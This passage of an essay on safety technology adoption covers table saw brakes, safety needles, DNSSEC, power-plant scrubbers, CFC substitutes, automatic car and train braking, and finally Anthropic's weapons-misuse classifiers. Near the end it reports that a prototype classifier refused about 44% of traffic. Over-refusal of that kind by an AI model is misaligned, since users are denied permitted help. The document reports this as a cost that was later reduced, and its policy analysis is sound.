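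A few organisations could also adopt the measures on behalf of many people. Hosting companies turned on encryption for customers who may never have heard of certificates. Compiler and operating system makers could include memory protections by default, and Google could set a policy for everyone who wrote code for Android. These organisations have technical staff who can judge a measure, and their work to install it can serve millions of users. A large AI developer is in a similar position when it adds a safeguard to a model that many people use.

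The costs that affected adoption fell almost to zero or turned into savings, and outsiders often paid for the reduction. Donors funded Let's Encrypt, chipmakers built protections into processors, and Android's engineers could use a language that others had developed. If certificates had become cheaper but not free, each hosting company would still have had to handle payments for millions of small sites. In the example of invented firms with different adoption thresholds, cost reductions this large would reach even the firms willing to pay very little.

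The adopters also benefited themselves. Encrypted sites avoided a warning that could drive visitors away, and Google spent less time repairing Android. Safeguards against the misuse of AI may benefit their developers much less, so premise 3 is likely to hold less often for those safeguards than it did here, unless a law or other outside pressure penalises developers for going without them.

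## Safety technology that was available and stayed unused

If cost is what keeps safety measures out of use, as premise 1 states, organisations should already be using the measures they can afford. Table saws, hospital needles and internet domain names are useful test cases because a working safety measure existed for years in each, yet most organisations that could have used it did not. The adoption condition helps identify the binding constraint, which is the obstacle whose removal would by itself lead to adoption.

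### Table saws that stop on contact with skin

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes wood into it by hand. SawStop, a company that the patent attorney Stephen Gass co-founded in 2000, makes saws that send a small electrical signal through the blade. Dry wood conducts electricity poorly and barely changes the signal, but skin changes it enough to trigger a brake. The brake stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table.

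The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tested one of these saws by moving an artificial finger into the blade at one metre per second. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) reports cuts between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres deep. Cuts of up to 4 millimetres generally heal without complications. SawStop has reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury, although that is the manufacturer's own count.

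Table saws with a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin have been on sale in the United States since 2004, but most table saws still lack one. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates that table saw blades caused 49,176 medically treated injuries in 2017, at a cost to society of $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 per injury. Amputations made up 9% of the injuries and 55% of the cost. Pain and suffering, which the agency values using jury awards, account for 69% of the total, so medical bills and lost work come to about $1.2 billion.

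The parts for the brake are cheap. In 2012 SawStop estimated that they cost about $58 per saw, and another firm estimated $74. Manufacturers would also have to redesign their saws to make room for the brake and withstand its force. The Power Tool Institute (PTI), the manufacturers' trade group, estimated that this would cost each company $2 million to $10 million, while Gass said SawStop had spent about $700,000 on tooling for its first bench saw. For bench saws, the light, portable kind that make up about 79% of sales, the CPSC's estimates of the price increase ranged from $193, based on a SawStop prediction, to $651, based on PTI's figures. Neither estimate includes royalties.

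The CPSC put the brake's full cost at $338 to $1,210 per bench saw, including replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw. It assumed that the brake would eliminate 90% of the cost of injuries, which is worth $3,153 over a bench saw's life. The brake therefore looks like a good bargain for society even at the high cost estimate. The agency's estimate of the net benefit for all table saws, $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, is somewhat too high because the agency calculated it as if the brake would prevent every injury. Applying the 90% assumption gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

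If buyers would pay nothing extra for the brake and no law required it, a manufacturer would recover the brake's cost only if it would otherwise have paid for about 6% of the harm the brake prevents (at a cost of $193) or about 21% (at $651). Manufacturers have paid for much less than that, because most injured users receive nothing from them.

Buyers could change this by paying more for a safer saw, and some do. ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule* reports that major contractors widely require such saws, while smaller contractors and hobbyists have not adopted them. Large contractors presumably bear more of the cost of an injury, through insurance and lost working time. SawStop's cheapest saw costs about $900, while an ordinary bench saw can cost as little as $129. Part of that gap is due to the quality of the saw, but adding even $193 would more than double the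 price of the cheapest models.

Buyers may also underestimate their own risk. About one bench saw in 180 injures someone each year, so most owners go a long time without an accident. Many woodworkers who wrote to the CPSC, including some SawStop owners, wanted the brake to remain optional. They said that users should rely on common sense and accept the danger.

### The dispute over licences

SawStop first tried to license the brake to established manufacturers. Gass had shown it to Ryobi by 2000, according to Iowa State University's case summary *Osorio v. One World Techs., Inc*. Talks with Ryobi, Emerson and Black & Decker failed. SawStop later sued about two dozen manufacturers and related companies, accusing them of conspiring to keep the technology off the market. It alleged that several manufacturers had met, agreed to keep their discussions confidential, and then stalled or made offers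 in bad faith, according to Midpage's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker*.

In 2015 a federal appeals court let part of the boycott claim proceed but dismissed the claim that the manufacturers had manipulated safety standards (Justia, *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2015). Three years later the same court ruled for the manufacturers because SawStop had sued too late (Justia, *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2018). The courts therefore never decided whether there had been a boycott.

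The manufacturers blamed SawStop's terms. They called the technology "commercially unproven" and the royalty demands unreasonable, according to Pro Remodeler's *SawStop Antitrust Lawsuit Gets Supreme Court Boost*. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* reports that they also objected to SawStop basing its royalty on the wholesale price of the entire saw. At a hypothetical royalty of 5%, a company would pay $50 on a $1,000 saw, nearly as much as the brake's parts cost, although most of the saw's value lies in its motor and table.

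They also had practical objections. Wet wood and hidden nails can set off the brake, which damages the blade and uses up a cartridge that costs about $100. Users can switch the brake off to cut wet wood, but then it gives no protection. The brake might also make the lightest saws heavier. Large contractors evidently find these drawbacks tolerable.

Liability gave manufacturers reasons both to adopt the brake and to avoid it. A floor installer named Osorio injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179, and a jury awarded him $1.5 million even though he had removed the blade guard. Abnormal Use's *First Circuit Upholds $1.5 Million Verdict Against Table Saw Manufacturer* reports that an appeals court upheld the award in 2011. A few more verdicts like this would not have made the brake pay for itself, because adding it to all of the roughly 517,000 bench saws sold each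 year would cost about $100 million by the low estimate, as much as 67 such awards.

A manufacturer that fitted the brake to one model could also make its other models harder to defend in court. Someone injured by a cheaper saw could ask why the company had not fitted the same device to it. A manufacturer that never adopts the brake avoids that argument, although Osorio's case suggests that claimants could already persuade a jury by pointing to SawStop's saws.

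Bosch's experience is the clearest evidence of what blocked adoption, because the company had already developed a safer saw. Its REAXX saw detected skin and used a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table without damaging the blade. In the CPSC's tests, it cut the artificial finger no deeper than 2.5 millimetres. Bosch said the design relied on technology from its own engineers and PTI (Fine Homebuilding, *Bosch Responds to SawStop Lawsuit*, 2016). But according to a US International Trade Commission notice, a judge at the commission found that the saw infringed two of the four SawStop patents at issue. In January 2017 the commission barred Bosch from importing and selling it.

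Patents were the binding constraint in 2017. Cost had not stopped Bosch from bringing the saw to market, and a cheaper brake would not have kept it there. Patents may not explain why Bosch never resumed American sales. The two companies settled in 2018, and the patents that Bosch had infringed have since expired, according to ToolGuyd's *Table Saws Might Still Require SawStop-Like Safety Tech*. The settlement is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether its terms, SawStop's other patents or poor commercial prospects kept Bosch away.

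### The failed attempt to require the brake

In April 2003, Gass and his colleagues asked the CPSC to set a mandatory standard. The agency formally began work on one in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023. The rule would have limited the cut in an artificial finger to 3.5 millimetres, left manufacturers free to choose the technology and given them three years to comply.

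The rule would have penalised manufacturers for leaving out the brake, but it would also have strengthened the patent holders' position. Peter Feldman, a CPSC commissioner, noted in *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop* (2023) that Gass had more than 100 patents on the technology. He wanted to know whether SawStop and its owner, the German group TTS, would license them on fair terms. TTS's North American chief executive had said in 2019 that he would not work out a licence structure while doing so might be "a futile exercise". TTS was waiting for a rule before setting the terms that the rule's critics wanted to see first.

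Small companies faced the greatest risk. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) criticised the CPSC for leaving out information on licence costs and on how the burden would vary with company size. The CPSC expected some small firms to leave the market if they could not get a licence. It also estimated that higher prices would reduce table saw sales by 17% to 50%. Some people who could no longer afford a saw might turn to more dangerous tools.

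SawStop pledged to give the public its most important remaining patent, which runs until 2033, if the rule became final. That answered part of the objection, but the company was still enforcing its patents, and in May 2024 it sued Felder, an Austrian manufacturer whose saw senses an approaching hand and uses electromagnets to pull the blade away. According to *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024), CPSC staff had identified Felder's system as a possible competitor.

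The CPSC announced in August 2025 that it would drop the proposed rule. Feldman, who had become acting chairman, said that regulations that "impose unnecessary costs, and reduce competition" were no longer priorities, according to the CPSC. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* reports that the Federal Trade Commission had also recommended abandoning the proposal, and that the National Consumers League opposed this recommendation. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September, 22 years after Gass's petition. Any new attempt would need a new proposal.

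### Needles that protect the nurse

Nurses who handle used needles can prick themselves and catch hepatitis or HIV. Safety-engineered needles have a shield that covers the point after use, or a mechanism that pulls the point back into the syringe. American hospitals could buy them well before 2000. But the hospitals, which paid for the needles and did not suffer the injuries, still mostly used conventional ones.

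In November 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that safer needles could prevent about 69,000 injuries a year in American hospitals. The needles would add roughly $70 million to $352 million to the hospitals' purchasing bills and save $37 million to $173 million in initial treatment for injured staff. On these figures alone, a hospital that bought them would probably have lost money. The figures leave out most of the harm to an injured nurse, including months of anxiety while waiting for test results and the possibility of a lifelong illness.

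Cost was therefore an obstacle. If research had cut the extra price of safer needles by at least half, many hospitals might have found them worth buying on financial grounds alone.

Purchasing contracts could still have prevented this. Hospitals buy many of their supplies through purchasing groups, which negotiate with manufacturers for many hospitals at once. Some contracts reward a hospital for buying nearly all of one type of product from a single supplier. Suppose, to use invented figures, a hospital spends $1 million a year on needles and would pay 10% more if it broke such an agreement. Moving $100,000 of its purchases to a rival would add $90,000 to the cost of the rest, so the rival would have to sell those needles for less than $10,000 to win the order.

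Retractable Technologies, which made a syringe with a retracting needle, sued the leading needle manufacturer, Becton Dickinson, and two large purchasing groups. It alleged that their contracts had kept its syringes out of hospitals. Becton Dickinson settled for $100 million in 2004 and the purchasing groups also settled, so no court ruled on whether the contracts were illegal.

Congress changed the hospitals' incentives with the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act, which took effect in 2001. The Act directed OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, to require employers to consider and use safer devices. Employers must also keep a log of injuries and review their plans every year to keep up with new technology, according to HealthDay's *'Needlestick' Law Linked to Drop in Health Worker Injuries*.

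Elayne Phillips and colleagues at the University of Virginia examined 23,908 injuries at 85 hospitals in ten states from 1995 to 2005. Injury rates were rising before the Act, but fell by about 38% in 2001 and stayed well below their earlier level through 2005, according to the University of Virginia's *New U.Va. Research Shows Federal Law Slashed Needlestick Injuries* (2012). In the same period, hospitals switched rapidly to safer devices and OSHA issued more citations for breaking the revised rules.

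The study had no comparison group of hospitals that the Act did not cover, and the Act was not the only influence. OSHA had required safer practices since 1991, and some hospitals had adopted the new needles early. ISHN's *Study needlestick safety act dramatically decreased sharps injuries* reports that the researchers still credited the Act with an independent effect, because the large fall in injuries came only after it passed.

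Operating rooms offer a rough comparison. In *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings Versus Nonsurgical Settings after Passage*, Jagger, Berguer and colleagues analysed 31,324 injuries at 87 hospitals from 1993 to 2006, nearly a quarter of them among surgical staff. Surgical injuries increased after the Act, although it applied to operating rooms too, and Jagger and colleagues noted that the requirement for safer devices had received little attention there. If staff everywhere had become more careful or stopped reporting injuries, surgical injuries should have fallen as well. The contrast strengthens the case that the new devices reduced injuries. It also shows that a legal requirement can have little effect where nobody acts on it.

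The technology kept improving after the law created a large market for it. By the Act's tenth anniversary, manufacturers had moved from simple shields to devices that protect the user without any extra step, according to Relias Media's *Needlesticks, sharps injuries dropping but safety device push must continue*. But the large fall in injuries had come earlier, when hospitals started buying the devices already on sale.

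### Signed domain names and a small discount

DNSSEC protects the system that turns a domain name into the numerical address of a server. When someone types a name into a browser, a computer called a resolver, usually run by their internet provider, looks up the address. An attacker who forges the answer can send the visitor to the wrong server. With DNSSEC, the owner of the name adds a digital signature to the answer, which the resolver can check to detect a forgery.

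DNSSEC software is free, and owners of .com names have been able to use DNSSEC since 2011. But Taejoong Chung and colleagues found in *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (2017) that only about 1% of names under .com, .net and .org were properly signed. Many of the leading registrars, the companies that sell domain names, either did not support DNSSEC or made customers take awkward manual steps.

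Signing a domain name with DNSSEC costs the owner little, but it brings almost no benefit unless resolvers check the signature. *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Chung et al., 2017) found that 82% of the resolvers studied requested DNSSEC records, but only 12% of those tried to validate them. Resolver operators have little reason to check signatures when so few names have them. Signing also carries a risk for the owner, because a mistake can make the site unreachable for everyone whose resolver does check. AI text watermarking has a similar weakness, since a watermark is useful only if someone looks for it.

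The Dutch and Swedish registries, which manage the endings .nl and .se, encouraged DNSSEC adoption by giving registrars a yearly discount of about a euro or less for each correctly signed name. By 2017 about half of .nl names and nearly half of .se names had DNSSEC, compared with less than 1% of .com names. The discount worked because many registrars also run the DNS servers for their customers' names. A registrar could automate the signing once and apply it to hundreds of thousands of names without asking each owner to do anything.

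Part of the difference may have other causes, since both registries also promoted DNSSEC and helped registrars with the technical work, and Sweden was an unusually early adopter. But Chung and colleagues found that some registrars fully set up DNSSEC for names that earned a discount and not for names under other endings. Those registrars already had the skills and software, so they probably did it for the discount.

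This case partly supports the cost argument. A small change in price led to wide adoption, which is consistent with premise 3. However, the discount let registrars earn money by using DNSSEC, which goes further than making it free. Where research cannot make a measure pay for itself, someone else may have to pay organisations to adopt it.

The discounts were less successful at producing good security. In *Economic Incentives on DNSSEC Deployment* (2018), Tho Le and colleagues studied how well operators had deployed DNSSEC under .nl and .se. Large operators had signed names in bulk but often neglected recommended practices, such as regularly replacing their signing keys. A registry can easily make a discount depend on valid signatures because it can check them automatically. Good key management takes longer to observe, and operators had no financial reason to do more than the discount required.

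Paying for correct signatures had some value, because adoption without such a check could be worse. Chung and colleagues found that 31% of the .com, .net and .org domains with DNSSEC were missing records that a resolver needs, so their owners had done the work of adopting it but received no protection.

### Constraints other than cost

The needle law and the domain discounts were each followed by wide adoption without any technical breakthrough. The table saw brake faced several obstacles at once, so removing one might not have been enough. Technical research can help with some of these obstacles, but it usually works around them instead of removing them.

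| Constraint | Example | Can technical research remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else bears the harm | Hospitals bought the needles, but nurses suffered the injuries. | No. It can lower the cost to what the adopter would gain, which may be very little. A law or a payment can change the incentive directly. |
| Liability | Saw manufacturers pay for few injuries, and a safer model could help people injured by their other saws to sue. | Mostly no. Evidence that a measure works can strengthen injured people's claims, but courts and legislators decide who pays. |
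| Patents | A trade ruling took Bosch's saw off the American market. | Sometimes. Engineers can design around a patent, but SawStop sued Felder over a different system. Licences or expiry are surer remedies. |
| Purchasing rules | A hospital could lose discounts on most of its needles by buying a few from a rival. | No. Even a much cheaper product can lose under such a contract, so the buyer or a court has to change the terms. |
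| Dependence on others adopting | A signed domain name protects visitors only if their resolvers check the signature. | Partly. Researchers can design measures that benefit the first adopter or work with existing systems. Otherwise the parties need to coordinate or someone has to pay them. |

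## Industries where a requirement or pledge came before the fall in cost

Manufacturers improved safety needles after the Needlestick Act created a large market for them. If other measures became cheap only after a law made them common, then premise 3, that lower cost brings adoption, has the order wrong for those measures.

### Scrubbers at coal-fired power stations

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which irritates the eyes, nose and throat and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes the gas by passing the exhaust through a chemical that binds the sulphur, usually wet limestone. The power company pays for the scrubber, but people and forests downwind get nearly all the benefit. Without a law, the company would therefore install one only if it cost almost nothing.

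Power stations in London used scrubbers as early as 1926, and the American government began funding research on them in 1955. But *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that only three commercial units were running at American power stations in 1971. Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year. In December 1970 Congress ordered national limits on sulphur dioxide, which regulators had to set without considering cost or technical feasibility. After that, inventors filed at least 76 patents a year in the period studied. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

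Taylor and colleagues found that new laws and regulations, including a bill that Congress debated but did not pass, accounted for 39% of the yearly variation in patenting, while government research spending accounted for 4%. In a smaller set of patents, chosen more carefully for relevance, regulation accounted for 64% and research spending for almost nothing. The method may favour regulation, because the researchers had to judge which years counted as a response to each law. Even so, research alone was probably not enough, because there were hardly any patents during fifteen years of public research.

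Public research still helped to defend the 1971 standard for new power stations, a contribution that patent counts don't measure. The standard gave companies a reason to invent, but it had to rest on adequately demonstrated technology. Power companies challenged it in court, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that it would not survive repeated lawsuits. The agency paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power station in 1972, then increased its spending sharply to prove that wet limestone scrubbers were workable and affordable.

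The early scrubbers corroded and clogged with scale, and crews sometimes had to clear the blockages with jackhammers or dynamite. Power companies learned to hire chemical engineers or train specialist operators instead of leaving the work to boiler staff. Records from 88 power stations show that each doubling of the electricity generated with wet limestone scrubbers lowered the cost of operating and maintaining them by 17%.

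New scrubbers also became cheaper to build. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, fitted the standard equation for such a decline:

y = a × x^(−b)

Here y is the cost of a new unit, x is the total capacity installed worldwide so far, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For scrubbers this was 0.89, a fall of 11%, so halving the cost takes about six doublings. In 1976 a scrubber for a standard 500-megawatt power station cost about $127 million in 1997 dollars. By the mid-1990s one that did the same job cost roughly half as much, and most of the fall came before 1990.

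The equation does not show that installing scrubbers made them cheaper. Research, operating experience and competition between suppliers all increased along with capacity, and Rubin and colleagues had too little data to separate their effects. But most of that experience and competition would not have existed if no one had bought scrubbers.

Selective catalytic reduction removes nitrogen oxides, another pollutant, from the exhaust gas of the same power stations. Japanese power stations started using it in the 1970s and German ones in the mid-1980s, after their governments set strict limits. American limits were loose enough to meet with modified burners, and no American coal-fired station installed the technology until 1993. By then American power companies had been buying scrubbers for about two decades, which shows they could install expensive equipment when the law required it.

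The United States tightened its limits on nitrogen oxides in the 1990s, after requirements in Japan and Germany had already lowered the cost of catalytic reduction. Its construction cost had fallen by 12% with each doubling of world capacity. The technology had also improved, and Popp (2004), in *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies*, found that American inventors built on earlier foreign patents.

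### How the wording of a rule shapes what gets cheaper

From the late 1970s, most new American coal-fired stations had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide, though stations with cleaner coal could remove less. A 1990 law replaced this requirement with tradable permits. A station needed a permit for each ton it emitted and could sell spare permits, so removing more than 90% became profitable.

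Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used records from American power stations to test whether the Act changed what people invented. Inventions patented before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not make them remove more pollution. Those patented in the 1990s cut running costs and also removed more pollution, with each year's inventions raising the share of sulphur dioxide removed by about 1.6 percentage points. Only 17% of the scrubbers installed under the old 90% rule removed more than 90%, while 73% of those installed after the change removed at least 95%.

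The average earlier patent cut a scrubber's running costs by only about $4,000 a year, out of roughly $3 million. Popp valued the savings from one such patent at $6.1 million over thirty years across the 174 scrubbers in the analysis. American companies at the time spent about $1.5 million on research per patent, counting patents of every kind, so the research looks like a good investment for the industry as a whole.

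Taylor and colleagues give permit trading less credit. They note that the best scrubbers could already remove 95% of sulphur dioxide by 1989, and that there was no lasting rise in patenting after 1990. Both accounts could be right if power stations under the old rule bought cheaper scrubbers that just met it, even though better designs were available. Popp tried to allow for slow uptake by assuming that a patent had its greatest effect 17 years after it was granted, and still found that the older patents had almost no effect on removal. But his data describe the scrubbers that companies chose to install, so he cannot fully separate advances in engineering knowledge from the law's effect on which scrubbers were worth buying.

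A requirement can lower the cost of compliance without improving protection beyond the required level. If a law required AI developers to have a misuse filter but set no standard for how well it had to work, they would have good reason to cut the filter's cost but little reason to make it more effective.

### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, make foam and clean microchips. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978, when manufacturers could easily switch to pumps and other propellants. Replacing them in refrigerators was harder because it required a new chemical that behaved much like the old one.

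Chemists had known of possible substitutes for CFCs since the 1930s. These were related gases with hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine, and they did less damage to ozone. But companies still had to find out whether these were toxic, learn to make them cheaply in bulk and redesign equipment to use them. According to *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021), some manufacturers began this work in the late 1970s and stopped around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign of a law that would make anyone buy them.

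DuPont (1986), the largest producer, wrote in a position statement that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to commercialise substitutes, and that with those incentives it could introduce them in volume in "roughly five years". Late that year the company came out in favour of worldwide limits on production (RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, 1986).

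In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a company couldn't escape the limits by moving production abroad. In the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, a DuPont spokeswoman said the treaty's cuts were unnecessary. She said the company had spent $15 million looking for alternatives but would need another five to seven years before it could produce them.

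Six months later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its chairman cited new evidence from a panel of scientists assembled by NASA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. The company also faced political pressure. Three senators had recently reminded it of its 1974 promise to stop production if CFCs proved harmful, and Congress was considering deeper cuts than the treaty's, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported. Substitutes for the main uses were still at least five years away, so having a finished product to sell was not the reason for DuPont's decision.

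One view is that substitutes made the treaty possible. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont helped to shape the international rules in its own interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and the company had identified promising alternatives. A worldwide rule would create a market for these more profitable chemicals, because competitors could not keep selling cheap CFCs to the same customers.

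Dugoua tested the opposite view, that the treaty made substitutes worth developing. She counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes and compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patenting on the substitutes was flat until 1987, then rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group. That figure is probably too high, because a patent that named three substitutes was counted three times. When Dugoua counted each patent once and used a different method of comparison, the increase was 135%.

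Patent applications for the substitutes rose gradually after the treaty. If companies had developed the substitutes in secret and waited for the treaty before filing, there should have been a rush of applications immediately afterwards. Most patents from DuPont and its rival Allied date from after 1989. But within weeks of the treaty, both companies filed a few patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some of the technology.

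The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the alarming scientific discoveries made in the same years. Scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 and attributed it to CFCs in March 1988. Dugoua found that patenting also rose for substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never see, which suggests that consumer pressure was not the main cause. But the discoveries would have led companies to expect stricter laws even without the treaty. Her results are therefore stronger evidence that expected regulation leads to research than that the Montreal Protocol alone did.

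The two views are largely compatible. Governments could agree to a 50% cut because industry thought it could develop substitutes in time, and industry paid for most of that development because of the cut. As the work progressed, stricter limits became easier to accept. Negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban in 1987, but amendments in 1990 and 1992 imposed one. DuPont also brought its own CFC deadline forward to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). Production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty.

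### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, radar or both to detect an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. Carmakers first sold it mainly on expensive models. Adding it to an ordinary car became much cheaper before there was any pledge or requirement, because sensors fell in price and other features, such as adaptive cruise control, began to use the same ones.

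In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold nearly all new cars in the United States pledged to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all of them by September 2022. They made the pledge to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for cars, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. The two organisations expected the pledge to make the braking standard up to three years sooner than a regulation would. Only four of the 20 companies had made it standard on more than half of their 2017 models, but by 2024 about 90% of new cars had it.

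Falling costs probably made the pledge acceptable to carmakers. A carmaker that added $100 to the price of a small car by fitting automatic braking might have lost sales to one that did not, but the pledge reduced this risk because nearly all carmakers promised to fit it. The Insurance Institute was already rewarding cars with automatic braking in its safety ratings, and without a comparable market that had no pledge, it is impossible to say how many cars would have had the feature anyway.

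In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cars that had automatic emergency braking along with a collision warning ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as similar cars without it. Customers could understand the feature, and insurers and regulators could test it, which made it easier for carmakers to commit to it publicly.

In April 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that requires much more than the pledge did. A car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and must detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark. As published, the rule gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA estimated the cost at only about $23 per car, because most new cars already had the necessary sensors. It expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

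The carmakers' main trade association said the 62-mile-per-hour requirement was practically impossible with available technology, and in January 2025 it asked a federal court to overturn the rule. The companies had accepted a pledge that spread technology they could already supply cheaply, but they resisted a rule that, if it survives, would give them a reason to develop that technology further.

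### Trains that stop by themselves

American railways adopted positive train control even though it never became cheap. The system tracks a train's position and speed and automatically stops the train if the driver is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began recommending such systems after two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969. For decades most railways didn't install them, and the Federal Railroad Administration didn't require them to, because it judged that the cost far exceeded the safety benefit.

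On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. The deaths made Congress willing to require positive train control, and within weeks it passed a law setting a deadline of the end of 2015 for main lines that carried passengers or certain dangerous chemicals. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the regulations, it estimated that the system would cost about $20 for every dollar of safety benefit. The cost would have had to fall by about 95% to match the benefit, and research had not achieved that.

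The law required railways to install positive train control by 2015, but the technology was not ready when it passed. American railways often run trains on one another's tracks, so each company's equipment had to work with everyone else's. The railways also had to develop software, install radios along tens of thousands of miles of track and refit their locomotives. As the deadline approached, several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals rather than break the law. Congress gave them until 2018, with extensions to 2020 for those that had made enough progress. While the railways were still installing the system, a passenger train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight people. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the accident.

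The railways finished in December 2020, when the system was running on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles the law covered. The largest freight companies put their spending at about $11.5 billion, and commuter railways spent around $4 billion more. Premise 3 can't explain this adoption. A strong enough requirement can get companies to adopt a measure at almost any price, as long as they can pay and can't easily leave the business.

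Cost still matters. If positive train control had been much cheaper in the 1980s or 1990s, regulators would have had a far better case for requiring it, and the railways would have had less reason to resist. An expensive mandate can also use up money that would do more good elsewhere. Most people killed on American railways are trespassers or are hit at level crossings, and positive train control prevents few of these deaths.

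### What research and rules do for each other

Research can lower a measure's cost, and it can also raise m, the expected penalty in the adoption condition, because lawmakers are more willing to require something they believe companies can do. The EPA's prototype scrubbers, for example, helped answer the claim that its standard was impossible to meet. A working example from safety researchers may therefore matter even if no company buys it at first.

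The expected cost of a measure can matter as much as its actual cost. Before the 1990 acid rain law, the electricity industry forecast that it would cost customers $5.5 billion a year at first, rising to $7.1 billion in 2000. A government review in 2003 put the cost at $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* (2015). New technology was only part of the reason. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from the western states, and switching fuels achieved more than half of the emissions reduction in 1995. The permit system allowed companies to use this cheaper method, which the old scrubber requirement had discouraged.

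Cost forecasts for regulations in general are less lopsided than this example. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Often the forecast was too high because the rule reduced pollution less than expected, so its benefits may have been smaller too. Lawmakers shouldn't assume that compliance will always be cheap, but an industry's warning that it will be ruinous is weak evidence on its own.

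Companies may also start research before a rule exists. Patenting on sulphur dioxide controls peaked in 1988, when many engineers expected Congress to pass a new acid rain law. Taylor and colleagues considered whether a government could prompt such research by threatening to regulate and never doing so, but they doubted that companies would keep believing the threat. They also criticised the policy of funding research and waiting for the technology to mature before requiring anything. Without customers, few companies invent, and nobody gains the operating experience that made scrubbers cheaper.

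Research that anticipates a rule can also be wasted. During the 1980s, engineers developed cheaper scrubbers that removed a moderate share of the sulphur, because they expected a law requiring some kind of scrubber at every power station. The 1990 law instead let companies burn low-sulphur coal at most stations and install highly effective scrubbers at a few others. This cost the companies less, and it removed most of the expected market for the moderately effective scrubbers.

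## What led AI developers to adopt or reject safeguards

American power companies and railways had little choice about installing scrubbers and train control once Congress acted. AI developers have had far more freedom to choose their safeguards, so their decisions are a better test of how much cost affects whether organisations adopt them.

Each decision could also have other explanations, which fit into different parts of the adoption condition. A safeguard's commercial benefit, b, rises if customers like it and falls if they dislike it. A law requiring the safeguard raises m, the expected penalty for going without it. A company's earlier promise also raises m, because the company may lose staff, customers and the trust of regulators if it publicly breaks that promise. An incident can persuade managers that an accident is more likely or would be worse than they had thought, which raises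 their estimate of the harm a safeguard prevents.

### Classifiers against misuse

Anthropic put its weapons classifiers into regular use in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards before release for models that crossed certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it said in a statement reprinted in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that it was "unable to rule out the need" for the stricter safeguards.

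This promise meant that Anthropic's own policy barred it from releasing its best model without an adequate safeguard. The lost sales would have been far larger than the cost of the extra computing that classifiers required. Anthropic could therefore accept the 23.7% computing overhead its researchers had reported a few months earlier, even if the classifiers brought in no customers.

Anthropic still had to make the safeguard practical before the release. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic, and the company could hardly have sold Opus 4 with it. Its researchers had removed most of the false refusals by early 2025, which made it possible to keep the promise. Computing overhead fell to roughly 1% only after the first adoption, so that reduction doesn't explain it.

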